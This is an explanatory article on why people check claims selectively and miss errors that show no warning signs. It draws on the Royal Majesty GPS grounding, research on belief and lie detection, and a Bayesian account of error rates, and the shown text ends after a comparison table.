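# When People Check a Claim, and Why They Miss Errors That Show No Warning Signs

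## What checking a claim involves, and why people do it selectively

Checking a claim, or verifying it, means comparing it with independent evidence, for example by looking up a date in a second book or reading a thermometer after hearing a forecast. People check only a small part of what they hear, read or see on a display, usually because something looked wrong to them. Psychologists have studied this habit in ordinary conversation, philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to take someone's word, and human-factors researchers, who study people at work with machines, have examined the problems it causes in cockpits and control rooms. Selective checking works well when errors are noticeable, but an error with no warning signs gives people no reason to check, so it can go uncorrected for a long time.

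### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people on board, it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

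The ship took its position from a GPS receiver, which calculates latitude and longitude from satellite signals. The autopilot steered by that position, correcting for wind and current, and a map on the radar screen showed it to the officer on watch. Fifty-two minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna on the roof of the bridge began to separate at its connector. The signal cut out, returned briefly, and then stopped for the rest of the voyage shortly before 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, and estimated the ship's position from the last good fix, its heading and its speed. This method does not account for drift from wind and current. An east-northeast wind was pushing the ship off its track at about half a mile an hour, according to Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*. At that rate, the ship would drift 2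 miles during a four-hour watch and, over 33 hours, roughly the 17 miles that put it on the shoal.

The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps like those of a wristwatch, lasting one second in all. From then on, its display showed the letters SOL, meaning that it had no valid satellite solution, and DR, for "dead reckoning". The letters were about an eighth of an inch high, and the receiver hung in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer usually sat. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant and read the ship's coordinates off the same small screen every hour, but they all testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage.

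The bridge also had louder alerts, but none of them sounded. The installer had never connected the receiver's external alarm. The autopilot was designed to sound an alarm if the GPS position and its own dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions agreed wherever the ship was. The receiver tagged its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed the autopilot to read the tag because its designers did not expect a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions. The depth alarm was set to 0 instead of the crew's usual 3 metres of water under the keel. The NTSB estimated that at the usual setting it might have warned the officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

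Evidence from outside the ship began to arrive only on the last evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the low sun kept him from seeing it as it passed 1.5 miles away. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west of the lanes, and the ship was off course by an amount that happened to put it where he expected BA on the radar. The second officer took over at 20:00. Half an hour later a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights to port. These were on Nantucket, whose radio towers are not normally visible from the lanes, about 30 miles away. The next buoy, BB, never appeared, but the second officer told the master he had seen it because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track".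 Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The officer acknowledged that report, as he had the others, and did nothing about it.

Throughout this time the crew had an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land and hung next to the GPS receiver. When the master looked at it after the grounding, it showed the ship's actual position. The navigator had compared the two receivers at about 12:30 on the first day, some twenty minutes before the cable began to fail, and found them within a mile of each other. The second officer said he did not use Loran-C to check the GPS. The chief officer said he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile, but according to Degani the ship was by then about 14 miles off course. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded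 that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots could only agree with the map on the screen. The master sensibly telephoned or visited the bridge repeatedly to ask about the buoys, but the second officer's answer about BB also came from the GPS. The cruise line's written instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify what to check the position against.

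This kind of accident can still happen with modern satellite navigation. *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (The Maritime Executive, 2024) reports that a faulty GPS unit nearly put the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar aground in May 2022, until a marine pilot intervened at the last minute.

### Warning signs, and errors that have none

A warning sign is any feature of a claim, its source or its setting that makes a person suspect an error. Whether a feature counts depends on the person. Red lights to port, for example, are a warning sign only to an officer who knows that the lanes have no red lights. An alert is a signal that a machine gives to report a problem, and it becomes a warning sign only if somebody notices it and takes it as one. The letters SOL and DR were an alert for 33 hours, but nobody took them as a warning sign. An unflagged error is one that has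 no warning sign the person would notice.

For more than a day, the Royal Majesty was close to a pure case of an error with no warning signs. Whether that was still true in the last two hours is debatable. The NTSB held that the strange lights, the missing buoy and the discoloured water should have compelled the second officer to verify his position by every means he had. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, object that the NTSB faults the officers for missing repeated indications even though its own report cites research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, rely on warning systems instead of manual checks, and follow the most conspicuous display. The objection has some force, and a detail in the NTSB's report supports it. At about 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave the position where it had seen her. The NTSB judged it reasonable that the second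 officer did not respond, partly because that position was some 17 miles from where he believed he was. An officer who trusted his screen would have thought the call was for another ship. But the lookouts' reports were about his own ship, and a longer radar range would have shown him Nantucket. It seems that the signs were noticeable but the map on the screen made them easy to explain away.

Three quantities help in thinking about cases like this. The first is the base rate of error, the share of a source's claims that are wrong. The ship's GPS had a low base rate of error. It had worked well since the ship entered service three years earlier, and the NTSB thought this record may have persuaded the officers that they didn't need the traditional second source.

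The detection rate is the share of actual errors that a person or a check catches. It depends on both the check and the kind of error. The autopilot's 200-metre alarm caught GPS positions that jumped around, and a crew that knew only this would have thought the alarm was good. But it could not catch a GPS receiver that was dead reckoning from the same inputs the autopilot used.

A false alarm is an alert or warning sign when nothing is wrong. False alarms waste time and lead people to turn alarms off. In harbour, the ship's depth alarm would have sounded continuously because the water was shallow, even though the ship was not in danger, so the crew routinely set it to 0 in port. On this voyage, it was still set to 0 at sea.

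### Four steps from claim to action

Between hearing a claim and acting on it, a person can take four steps: suspect an error, attempt a check, detect the error, and change the decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes nearly the same steps with three terms. The paper is about chatbots and assistants offered by companies, hospitals or public bodies, which can give plausible but false answers ("hallucinations"). It defines skepticism as recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need verification, verification as checking the answer against one or more other sources, and reliance as whether the answer affects the decision. Verification covers both attempting a check and detecting the error, since a person can do the first without the second.

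An everyday example shows how the steps are separate. On a Sunday, a friend tells a dinner guest that the last train home leaves at 23:40, but the last Sunday train leaves at 22:40.

- She suspects nothing. The friend has lived there for years and the time sounds right. A timetable hangs in the hall, she can read it perfectly well, and she would leave at once if she knew.
- She suspects, and does not check. She half remembers that Sunday trains stop early, but her phone is in her coat and the conversation is good.
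- She checks, and does not detect the error. She opens the weekday page, finds 23:40, and goes back to the table more confident than before.
- She detects the error, and does not change her plan. She finds the right page at 22:15, tells herself that the trains always run late, and stays for dessert.

All four evenings end with the guest on an empty platform, so someone who saw only that outcome could not tell which step had failed. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, reminding the guest that friends can be wrong does not help if the guest misread the page.

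A person can also succeed at a later step without the earlier ones. The guest may know that her friend is careless about times and leave at ten to be safe. She then avoids relying on the claim without having checked it or found anything wrong with it. Or she may read the timetable before every late train, regardless of what anyone has told her. She then checks without having suspected anything, and this is the only one of these routes that would show her an error with no warning sign.

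On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer's failure with the BA buoy belongs to the third step. Comparing a radar target with a buoy's charted position is a real check, because the radar echo does not come from the GPS, but it could not distinguish one buoy from another. The lights would have distinguished them, since the BA buoy flashes four times at 20-second intervals and the wreck buoy flashes every 2.5 seconds, but he could not see the buoy and did not think he needed to. With the BB buoy, the second officer noticed that something was missing, supplied an explanation ("perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy") and did not go on to check.

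Research often blurs the distinctions between skepticism, verification and reliance. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI systems. They mark all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism, but none as examining all three. If a warning label doesn't change people's decisions, a study that records only decisions can't show whether they ignored the label, doubted the answer but did nothing, or checked it badly.

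The same review separates two sources of doubt. Output-based skepticism arises when the answer itself is implausible, inconsistent, or in conflict with what the person already knows. Category-based skepticism comes from knowing that a kind of content, such as citations or policy terms, is more error-prone or carries higher stakes. The second kind is attractive because it can arise even when the particular answer doesn't look wrong. But none of the studies under review compared a risky category with a safer one, so the evidence that people actually doubt in this way is still thin.

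### Why nobody checks everything

Checks take time, and most of what people learn from ordinary sources is true. Some invented figures show how quickly the cost mounts. Take a thousand claims of which ten are wrong, and suppose that each check takes two minutes and always finds the error. Checking all of them takes over 33 hours. Now suppose that nine of the ten errors carry a warning sign, and that fifty of the correct claims look suspicious too. Someone who checks only what looks suspicious makes 59 checks, spends about two hours, and catches nine errors out of ten. Hardly anyone would pay another 31 hours for the tenth, unless that one could sink a ship. (Whether a given check pays depends on what it costs, how likely the error is and how much harm it would do.)

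Selective checking works in this example because nine out of ten errors carry a warning sign. If only one in ten did and everything else stayed the same, the person would make 51 checks instead of 59, which would feel about as diligent, but would catch one error instead of nine. The person would also be reassured, because finding one mistake in 51 checks suggests a better source than finding nine in 59, even though the two sources are equally bad. The person would have to check some claims that looked fine to discover this.

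The officers of the Royal Majesty knew from experience that the GPS could go wrong. Interference or an obstructed antenna would degrade the signal for a few minutes, the map would jump about on the screen, and the autopilot's position alarm would usually sound. They called this "chopping" and had a routine for dealing with it. In their experience, then, they could see and hear when a GPS position was bad, so a steady map with no alarm meant the position was good. The letters SOL and DR had also appeared during those episodes, and the NTSB suggested that the officers had perhaps learned to pay them little attention. Human-factors researchers use the term "automation complacency" for watching a machine less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant, though here the machine's past faults misled the crew as much as its reliability did.

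Still, the officers had little justification for saving effort this way. Skipping a check makes the most sense when checking is slow and mistakes do little harm, but on the bridge checking was quick and a mistake could do serious harm. Every hour, an officer stood at the chart table to copy down the GPS position, within arm's reach of the Loran-C receiver.

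## How people come to doubt a claim

Default acceptance means treating a claim as true without having considered whether it is. On his last watch, the second officer of the Royal Majesty read the GPS coordinates as the ship's position, apparently without asking himself whether they were correct. Some psychologists think that people accept whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Others think that people judge claims from the start, and mostly believe them because most of what they hear is true. On the first view, a warning sign has to overturn an existing belief, while on the second it only has to sway a judgement that is still open.

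### Whether understanding a statement means believing it

René Descartes thought that people could understand an idea first and then decide whether to believe it, whereas Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea included accepting it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) explains the difference with two libraries. In Descartes's library, the librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every factual book, so a book with no tag is one that nobody has read yet. In Spinoza's library, the librarian tags only the novels. This saves work because there are few of them, but a novel she hasn't tagged yet looks like a factual book. If both librarians have time to finish, nobody outside can tell the systems apart. If somebody interrupts them before they tag a new novel, Descartes's librarian will say that she doesn't know what it is, but Spinoza's will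 call it factual.

The experiment tried to interrupt people just after they learned whether a statement was true or false. Thirty-five students at the University of Texas sat at a computer, supposedly to learn Hopi vocabulary. They saw 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The Hopi words were nonsense, so students couldn't use prior knowledge to judge the sentences. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On a few trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later, the computer asked questions such as whether a twyrin was a doctor. Students correctly identified 55% of the true sentences without an interruption and 58% with one. Interruption reduced the share of false sentences they correctly identified from 55% to 35%.

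Gilbert and colleagues took this asymmetry as support for Spinoza. They argued that interrupted students had not simply forgotten the sentence and guessed "true", because students who wrongly thought they recognised a sentence they had never seen called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). But the effect is smaller than it first looks, because only part of the lost accuracy came from students calling false sentences true. Interruption raised the share of false sentences called true from 21% to 33%, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rest of the lost accuracy came from students who answered that they had no information or had never seen the sentence. Since each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, the main result rests on about 70 answers.

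Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested the same idea on prison sentencing. Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a string of numbers crawling across the screen. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and just under 6 when they made it look milder. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 and 6 years, respectively.

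Later research found that the effect depends heavily on how much a reader learns from knowing that a statement is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that a reader who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor knows almost nothing more about it, since it could still be anything else. But a reader who learns that a man does not own a television can infer that he is unusual, perhaps bookish, and remember that instead of a statement with "false" attached to it. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 Princeton students 48 statements about people in photographs, half of them informative when false. Interruption made students misremember false statements as true only when the falsehood was uninformative.

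In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised words that fitted the statement faster when they had learned that it was true than when they did not yet know whether it was. If they had automatically believed every statement, they should have been equally fast in both cases.

What people already know also affects whether they doubt a claim. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the interruption experiment with real assertions and 36 psychology students. Some assertions were about things everybody is sure about, such as "Soft soap is edible", and others were about things few people know, such as whether toothpaste contains sulfur. For false assertions that students knew little about, interruption cut correct answers from 55% to 45%. (Late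 answers counted as wrong, so 45% does not mean worse than guessing.) For false assertions that clashed with firm knowledge, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. So firm knowledge protects people well, though perhaps not completely.

Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, revisited the Hopi experiment and varied how plausible the sentences were. They registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible sentences, which participants seem to have taken as false from the start.

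One set of experiments gives contrary evidence. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, turned the crime reports into recordings in which one voice read the true statements and another read the false ones. Half of their 74 students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. All the students knew which voice to disregard, but the false statements still swayed their judgements of the criminals, about equally whether or not they had to count. Another experiment found a weaker bias when the statements came as a list instead of a story. Many of the experiments that count against Gilbert used lists, so they may understate how readily people absorb a false detail from a coherent account.

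The philosophical essay *Belief* still defends Spinoza's position that people accept everything first, partly because people draw further conclusions from information they took in while distracted. But it is hard to see how this could be true if plausibility and knowledge make such a difference at the first moment. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that people tend to accept a statement when they have nothing to compare it with, and easily lose track of a "false" label that somebody else has attached to it. None of the experiments with labels tested whether readers would have noticed the falsehood on their own. In working life, a latitude on a GPS display is about the closest equivalent to a sentence about twyrins, since an officer cannot tell from the digits whether they are right.

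### Truth-default theory and its rivals

In conversation there is more to go on than a sentence on a screen. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, published truth-default theory in 2014 to explain when people suspect that someone is lying to them. In his own summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine writes that people not only tend to believe others but do not even think of doing otherwise. Something has to bring the possibility of deception to mind, and Levine calls it a trigger. His list has five kinds:

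- The speaker has a motive to lie, as when a man describes the car he is selling.
- The speaker's demeanor seems dishonest.
- The message is incoherent.
- The message conflicts with something the listener knows about the world.
- A third party tips the listener off.

A weak trigger may have no effect. If a trigger is strong enough to cross a threshold, the listener becomes suspicious and looks for evidence, either in memory or from other sources. She may then decide that the speaker is lying, or go back to believing him.

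Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people watch or listen to speakers and judge which ones are lying. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports an average score of 54% across hundreds of these studies, where guessing would give 50%. People also answer "honest" too often, even when the experimenter has warned them to expect lies. Suspicion makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports that the gains and losses cancel out.

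Levine thinks that even 54% is too high for ordinary life, because an experimenter who asks whether a speaker is honest has already raised the question. He notes that psychologists often plant an assistant who pretends to be another participant, and that the real participants almost never suspect it. This is an observation from experience, not a controlled measurement, but it fits the theory better than any result from a study in which people knew they were supposed to judge honesty.

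Believing people can still be a good policy, as some invented figures show. Suppose a suspicious listener accepts 70 of every 100 true statements and rejects 38 of every 100 lies. In a laboratory where half of the statements are lies, she judges 54% of them correctly. In an ordinary week, when perhaps 2 statements in 100 are lies, she judges about 69% correctly, because she rejects about 29 of the 98 true ones. A friend who believes everything judges 98% correctly that week but catches no lies, so whether he is better off depends on how much harm the two lies do him.

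The psychologist Chris Street accepts that people usually believe each other but denies that they do so by default. In his account, called ALIED for "adaptive lie detector" (Street, 2015), listeners combine evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail it contains, with general knowledge, such as the belief that salespeople often lie. They rely more on general knowledge when the particular evidence is weak. Because most clues to lying are weak and most people are honest, they usually believe what they hear.

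The reasoning is Bayesian: the listener starts with a probability and adjusts it by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks that one car seller in four lies about past accidents, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 3. The seller hesitates before answering. If hesitation is twice as common among liars, the odds become 2 to 3, or a 40% chance of a lie. If it is just as common among honest sellers, the odds stay at 1 to 3, and the buyer's judgement depends entirely on his experience of sellers. In both cases he had some doubt before the seller hesitated, so doubt does not require a trigger.

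Street has two main objections to Levine. The first is that the list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads a person to suspect a lie can be counted as a trigger afterwards, which makes it hard to make a prediction that could fail. This seems right, although the five listed triggers are specific enough to test one at a time. Street also objects that people can be biased towards disbelief when the setting calls for it. Police officers who expect suspects to lie show this bias, and in some experiments people judged "lie" as quickly and easily as "truth". If belief came first and disbelief took extra work, "lie" judgements should have been slower and harder. Levine says that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. He could also reply that those participants had left the default state as soon as somebody asked them to judge.

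In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and several colleagues defend people against the charge of gullibility on evolutionary grounds. They argue that communication could not have lasted if listeners had no protection against being misled, because listeners who lost by listening would have stopped, and speakers would then have had no reason to talk. People must therefore have ways to filter what they hear, and the paper describes two. People judge whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and they compare the content with what they already believe. Mercier's 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* adds that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and that people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

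The experiments on knowledge and plausibility fit this view well. But vigilance is a response to certain kinds of evidence, so it does little for someone who has none. A GPS receiver has no motives to suspect, and the Royal Majesty's officers had found theirs reliable.

Levine and Street, who hold the two main rival theories, compare them in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024). They agree that the theories lead to many of the same predictions about behaviour and that both treat belief as useful, but they disagree about the process. Levine thinks belief is passive and that people need a trigger to judge that someone is lying. Street thinks people reach "lie" and "truth" judgements in the same way, by weighing whatever evidence they have according to how informative they think it is. Levine sees the benefit of believing as efficient communication, which he considers more important than catching lies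 as they happen.

Three kinds of evidence could separate the theories. The most direct would show whether people consider the truth of a statement without being prompted. Asking them would itself be a prompt, so a researcher would have to record something they do on their own, such as opening a source within reach. A researcher could also strengthen the evidence against a statement in small steps. Belief should fall a little at each step if people weigh evidence continuously, but hold steady and then drop suddenly if they have a threshold. An average over many people could hide the sudden drop, because each person may have a different threshold. Finally, a researcher could tell people how often a source is wrong and then give them a claim from it that looks normal. On Street's account, they should believe the claim a little less, while on Levine's they should do so only if the information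 about the source was alarming enough to act as a trigger.

For most errors without a warning sign, though, the dispute makes little practical difference. People will believe the claim whether they assume that a reliable source is right or conclude it from experience.

### The speaker's manner and motives

Most people say they can recognize a liar by how the person looks or acts. *Deception detection research*, a paper on that research and the philosophy of testimony, describes a survey that asked people how they can tell when someone is lying. The most common answer, given by 63.7%, was that liars avoid eye contact. Another 28% said that liars are nervous. Fewer than 1% mentioned a motive for lying or a later confession.

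Eye contact is almost useless as a sign of lying. According to Levine, the same behaviour can point to lying in one person and to honesty in another, so the effects nearly cancel out across people. He also finds that some people seem honest or dishonest to nearly everyone, whatever they say, so listeners believe smooth liars and doubt honest people who are awkward. However, people may rely on eye contact less than they claim. Street cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, showing that listeners in practice use the more informative clues. Their low scores would then be mainly due to the clues being weak.

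Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies through information unrelated to how the liar behaved. Sanchez describes 2002 research by Park and colleagues in which people recalled lies they had uncovered. Most of these lies came from friends, partners or relatives, and people discovered them in this way hours, weeks or months afterwards. Later studies have found the same. People cannot recall lies they never discovered, so these studies show how people discover lies but not how many they discover.

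A motive is a better clue than a nervous manner, at least for deliberate lies. Street cites an experiment in which participants knew the motive behind each statement and got almost all of their judgements right, but in that experiment the motive always gave away the answer. Real motives are rarely so informative, since an honest seller wants to sell his car too. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* tested a more realistic case with three statements about sexual harassment. With no further background, most participants judged all three to be true. Information suggesting a motive to lie made them less inclined to believe a statement, except when the statement was of high quality. (CBCA stands for criteria-based content analysis, a method for scoring a statement on features thought to be more common in true accounts.)

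Honest mistakes give a listener much less to notice than lies do. A friend who gets a train time wrong has no motive to mislead, and she sounds sincere because she believes what she says. Of the triggers on Levine's list, only incoherence, conflict with known facts and a tip from someone else can reveal an honest error.

### Conflict with what a person already knows

People usually notice without trying when a claim contradicts something they firmly know. Richter and colleagues call this process epistemic monitoring. A reader understands a sentence by building a picture of the situation it describes from the words and whatever related knowledge comes easily to mind. Because she uses the words and the knowledge together, she notices when they conflict. In one study that Richter and colleagues review, people read the sentences "Dorothy poured the bucket of water on the bonfire" and "The fire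 grew hotter". They then answered more quickly when asked whether water puts out fire, which suggests that they had already called the fact to mind.

Richter and colleagues also showed that readers register whether a sentence is true even when its truth is irrelevant to their task. They gave people simple assertions one word at a time and asked them to judge only the spelling of individual words. People had more trouble answering "yes" to a correctly spelled word when it completed a false assertion.

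However, readers' knowledge helps them catch an error only if it comes to mind at the right moment and they compare it with the claim closely enough to see the difference. A well-known example of people missing an error is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and the experimenters had told them that some questions might have something wrong with them. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, people noticed.

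Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a well-known story about water, so "Moses" fits well enough in place of "Noah" for someone busy working out an answer. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty similarly took a radar target for the BA buoy because it appeared roughly where he expected the buoy to be. In both cases the person had the right knowledge, but used it only to check that the name or target was the right kind of thing.

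In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found a different failure, which they call "knowledge neglect". Students first read a set of statements and rated how interesting they were. They then judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and finally took a test of what they knew. One false statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. The researchers had expected knowledge to block the effect of repetition, but students rated a false statement as truer if they had read it before, even when they later gave the right answer on the test. The shift was one of degree, so it doesn't show that repetition can make people believe anything.

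Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations by fitting mathematical models to a second experiment. In one model, people search their memory first and go by how familiar a statement feels only if they find nothing. In the other, they go by the feeling first and search their memory only if the statement doesn't feel easy to take in. The second model fitted better. If that is right, people can fail to notice that a statement conflicts with what they know because it is easy to take in and so they don't search their memory.

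Readers can also pick up false facts from fiction. Pantazi and colleagues cite 2006 work by Marsh and Fazio in which this happened even though the stories were easy to follow and should have left readers plenty of attention to spare.

Richter's and Fazio's results are broadly compatible. Richter's students had to remember whether assertions were true, and the strong assertions concerned facts on which everyone in a pilot group had agreed. Fazio's students knew the relevant facts less vividly, and repetition had already made some of the statements more believable. Prior knowledge seems to work best as a warning sign when it is certain and comes to mind quickly, and when the claim differs greatly from it. Many serious errors do not meet these conditions, since a wrong dose, date or distance is often a plausible number where the reader expects one.

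### Difficulty and the feeling of rightness

Fluency is how easily a person reads or understands a statement. If easy statements seem true, difficult ones may make people suspicious and therefore more careful. Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs five cents. Of the students who read the questions in clear type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, pale italics.

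The result became popular, partly because it promised that people would think better if they simply read a worse font. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the first experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 participants, and found that hard-to-read type had no effect on how many problems people solved. They also found no benefit in particular groups, such as people with higher ability, or in particular settings. People took slightly longer over the hard-to-read type, but they seem to have spent the extra time reading it. The original study had only 40 students, so a large difference could easily have come about by chance.

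This failure counts only against the claim that difficult reading makes people think more analytically. It does not undermine the effect of repetition, so easy reading may still make people less suspicious, even if difficult reading does not make them check more carefully. That would be a problem for people who read text from AI systems, because such text is nearly always easy to read, whether or not it is correct.

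How long people think seems to depend on how confident they feel about their first answer. In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues reported four experiments on this "feeling of rightness", with a total of 300 participants. People gave the first answer that came to mind for problems in logic or probability, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider. In all four experiments, those who felt less sure spent longer rethinking and were more likely to change their answer. The feeling depended largely on how quickly the first answer came, with faster answers feeling more right.

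How quickly an answer comes to mind is a poor guide to its truth on the very problems where people need a guide. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, so it feels right, just as the correct answer to an easy question does. A person who stops there never does the thinking that would show her the mistake. The participants were judging their own answers, so applying the result to claims people hear from others requires a further assumption. That assumption seems reasonable when a claim matches what a person was about to say herself, since a friend who confirmed "ten cents" would be very convincing.

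### Unwelcome conclusions and the presence of other people

People also examine a claim more closely when they dislike it. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment in which students tested themselves for a fictitious enzyme deficiency said to cause pancreatic illness. The students dipped a strip of yellow paper in their saliva and watched for it to change colour. Some had been told that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper, so it stayed yellow for everybody.

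Both groups therefore saw the same thing, but it was good news for one and bad news for the other. Students with the bad result took about half a minute longer to accept that the test was finished, and they rated it as less accurate. Around half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of those with the good result.

Their extra effort would not have revealed the error, however, because dipping the same paper into the same saliva repeats the test without comparing the result with anything independent. The officers of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake when they plotted the GPS position on a second chart. The students with good news were no better informed than the others, and they had even less reason to check. False reassurance is often more dangerous than a false alarm, and people are less inclined to question it.

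Some doubt about unwelcome news is reasonable. A healthy young person has reason to think that a rare deficiency is unlikely and that a surprising test result may be a mistake. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone doubts a result because she dislikes it or because it doesn't fit what she already believed. Ditto and Lopez designed the experiment to make dislike the main difference between the groups, but most students probably also expected a good result.

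The presence of other people can affect whether someone checks a claim, even if those people say nothing about it. In 2017 Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar reported eight experiments in which people judged ambiguous statements, such as news headlines, and earned money according to how well they did. They could call a headline true or false, or mark it for fact-checking. People checked less when they felt that others were present, even when the only sign of them was a list of other users' names on the screen. The others did not comment on the headlines or claim to have checked them.

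Jun, Meng and Johar favour the explanation that people feel safer in a crowd and let down their guard, over the explanation that they leave the work to others. They found that putting people in a vigilant frame of mind just beforehand increased checking when others were present, which supports their view. The headlines and rewards were somewhat artificial, and the experiments do not show how large the effect is on a real social media site. But they do show that the same person can check a claim in one setting and let the same claim pass in another.

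### Which warning signs track error

A warning sign helps people find errors only if it appears more often with false claims than with true ones. Incoherence is the clearest example, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true, although people can't tell from the contradiction alone which one is wrong. Conflict with what a person already believes is also a useful sign, as long as those beliefs are correct. If they are not, a true correction or discovery will surprise her just as a false claim would, and she has to work out whether the claim or her own belief is wrong.

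A tip from a third party is only as reliable as the tipster's information. A motive to lie is some evidence of deception, but it doesn't help people spot honest mistakes. A dishonest manner is very weak evidence even of deception.

The remaining signs mostly reflect a person's own state or surroundings. Type that is hard to read only slows her down. A low feeling of rightness means that an answer came slowly, which is useful when slow answers are usually wrong but misleading when the wrong answer is tempting and comes quickly. Whether she dislikes a conclusion depends on what she hopes is true, so she will question accurate bad news and accept false reassurance. The presence of other people changes how alert she is, regardless of what she is reading.

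This makes it hard for people to judge from experience how good their suspicions are. Someone who doubts claims she dislikes or finds hard to read will check a fair number of them and occasionally find a mistake, because any large enough set of claims contains some. She would find as many by checking the same number of claims at random.

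## What the absence of a warning sign tells you

According to truth-default theory and its rivals, people mostly believe a claim when nothing about it seems wrong. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much the lack of a warning sign lowers the chance of an error. Bayes' rule gives a way to work that out, where the evidence is that somebody looked at the claim and noticed nothing wrong with it.

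### Calculating the chance of an error

Let *e* be the source's base rate of error, *m* the share of its wrong claims that show no warning sign, and *c* the share of its correct claims that show none. Then a share *e* × *m* of all its claims are wrong but look fine, and a share (1 − *e*) × *c* are correct and look fine. The chance that a claim is wrong, given that it looks fine, is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

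(*e* × *m*) / (*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *c*)

The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of wrong claims for each correct one. Dividing the first share by the second gives:

odds of an error when nothing looks wrong = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*m* / *c*)

The odds that a claim is wrong, before anyone looks at it, are *e* / (1 − *e*). Seeing no warning sign multiplies those odds by *m* / *c*. If this ratio is 0, every error shows a sign, so a claim without one must be correct. If it is 1, wrong and correct claims look fine equally often, so the chance of an error doesn't change. The ratio can exceed 1 for someone whose beliefs about a subject are mostly mistaken. She will find true claims suspicious and false ones natural, so the claims that look fine to her are more likely to be wrong than the source's claims in general.

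Most correct claims look fine, so *c* is usually close to 1, and the chance of an error is roughly *e* × *m*. To estimate this, a person needs to know how often the source is wrong and what share of its errors she would miss. The second is much harder to learn because it depends on errors she hasn't noticed.

### A more accurate source with better-hidden errors

The table compares two invented sources. In both, 5% of the correct claims look suspicious.

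| Per 1,000 claims | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong claims with a warning sign | 80 | 3 |
| Wrong claims without one | 20 | 27 |
| Correct claims without one | 855 | about 922 |
| All claims without one | 875 | about 949 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 2.3% | 2.8% |

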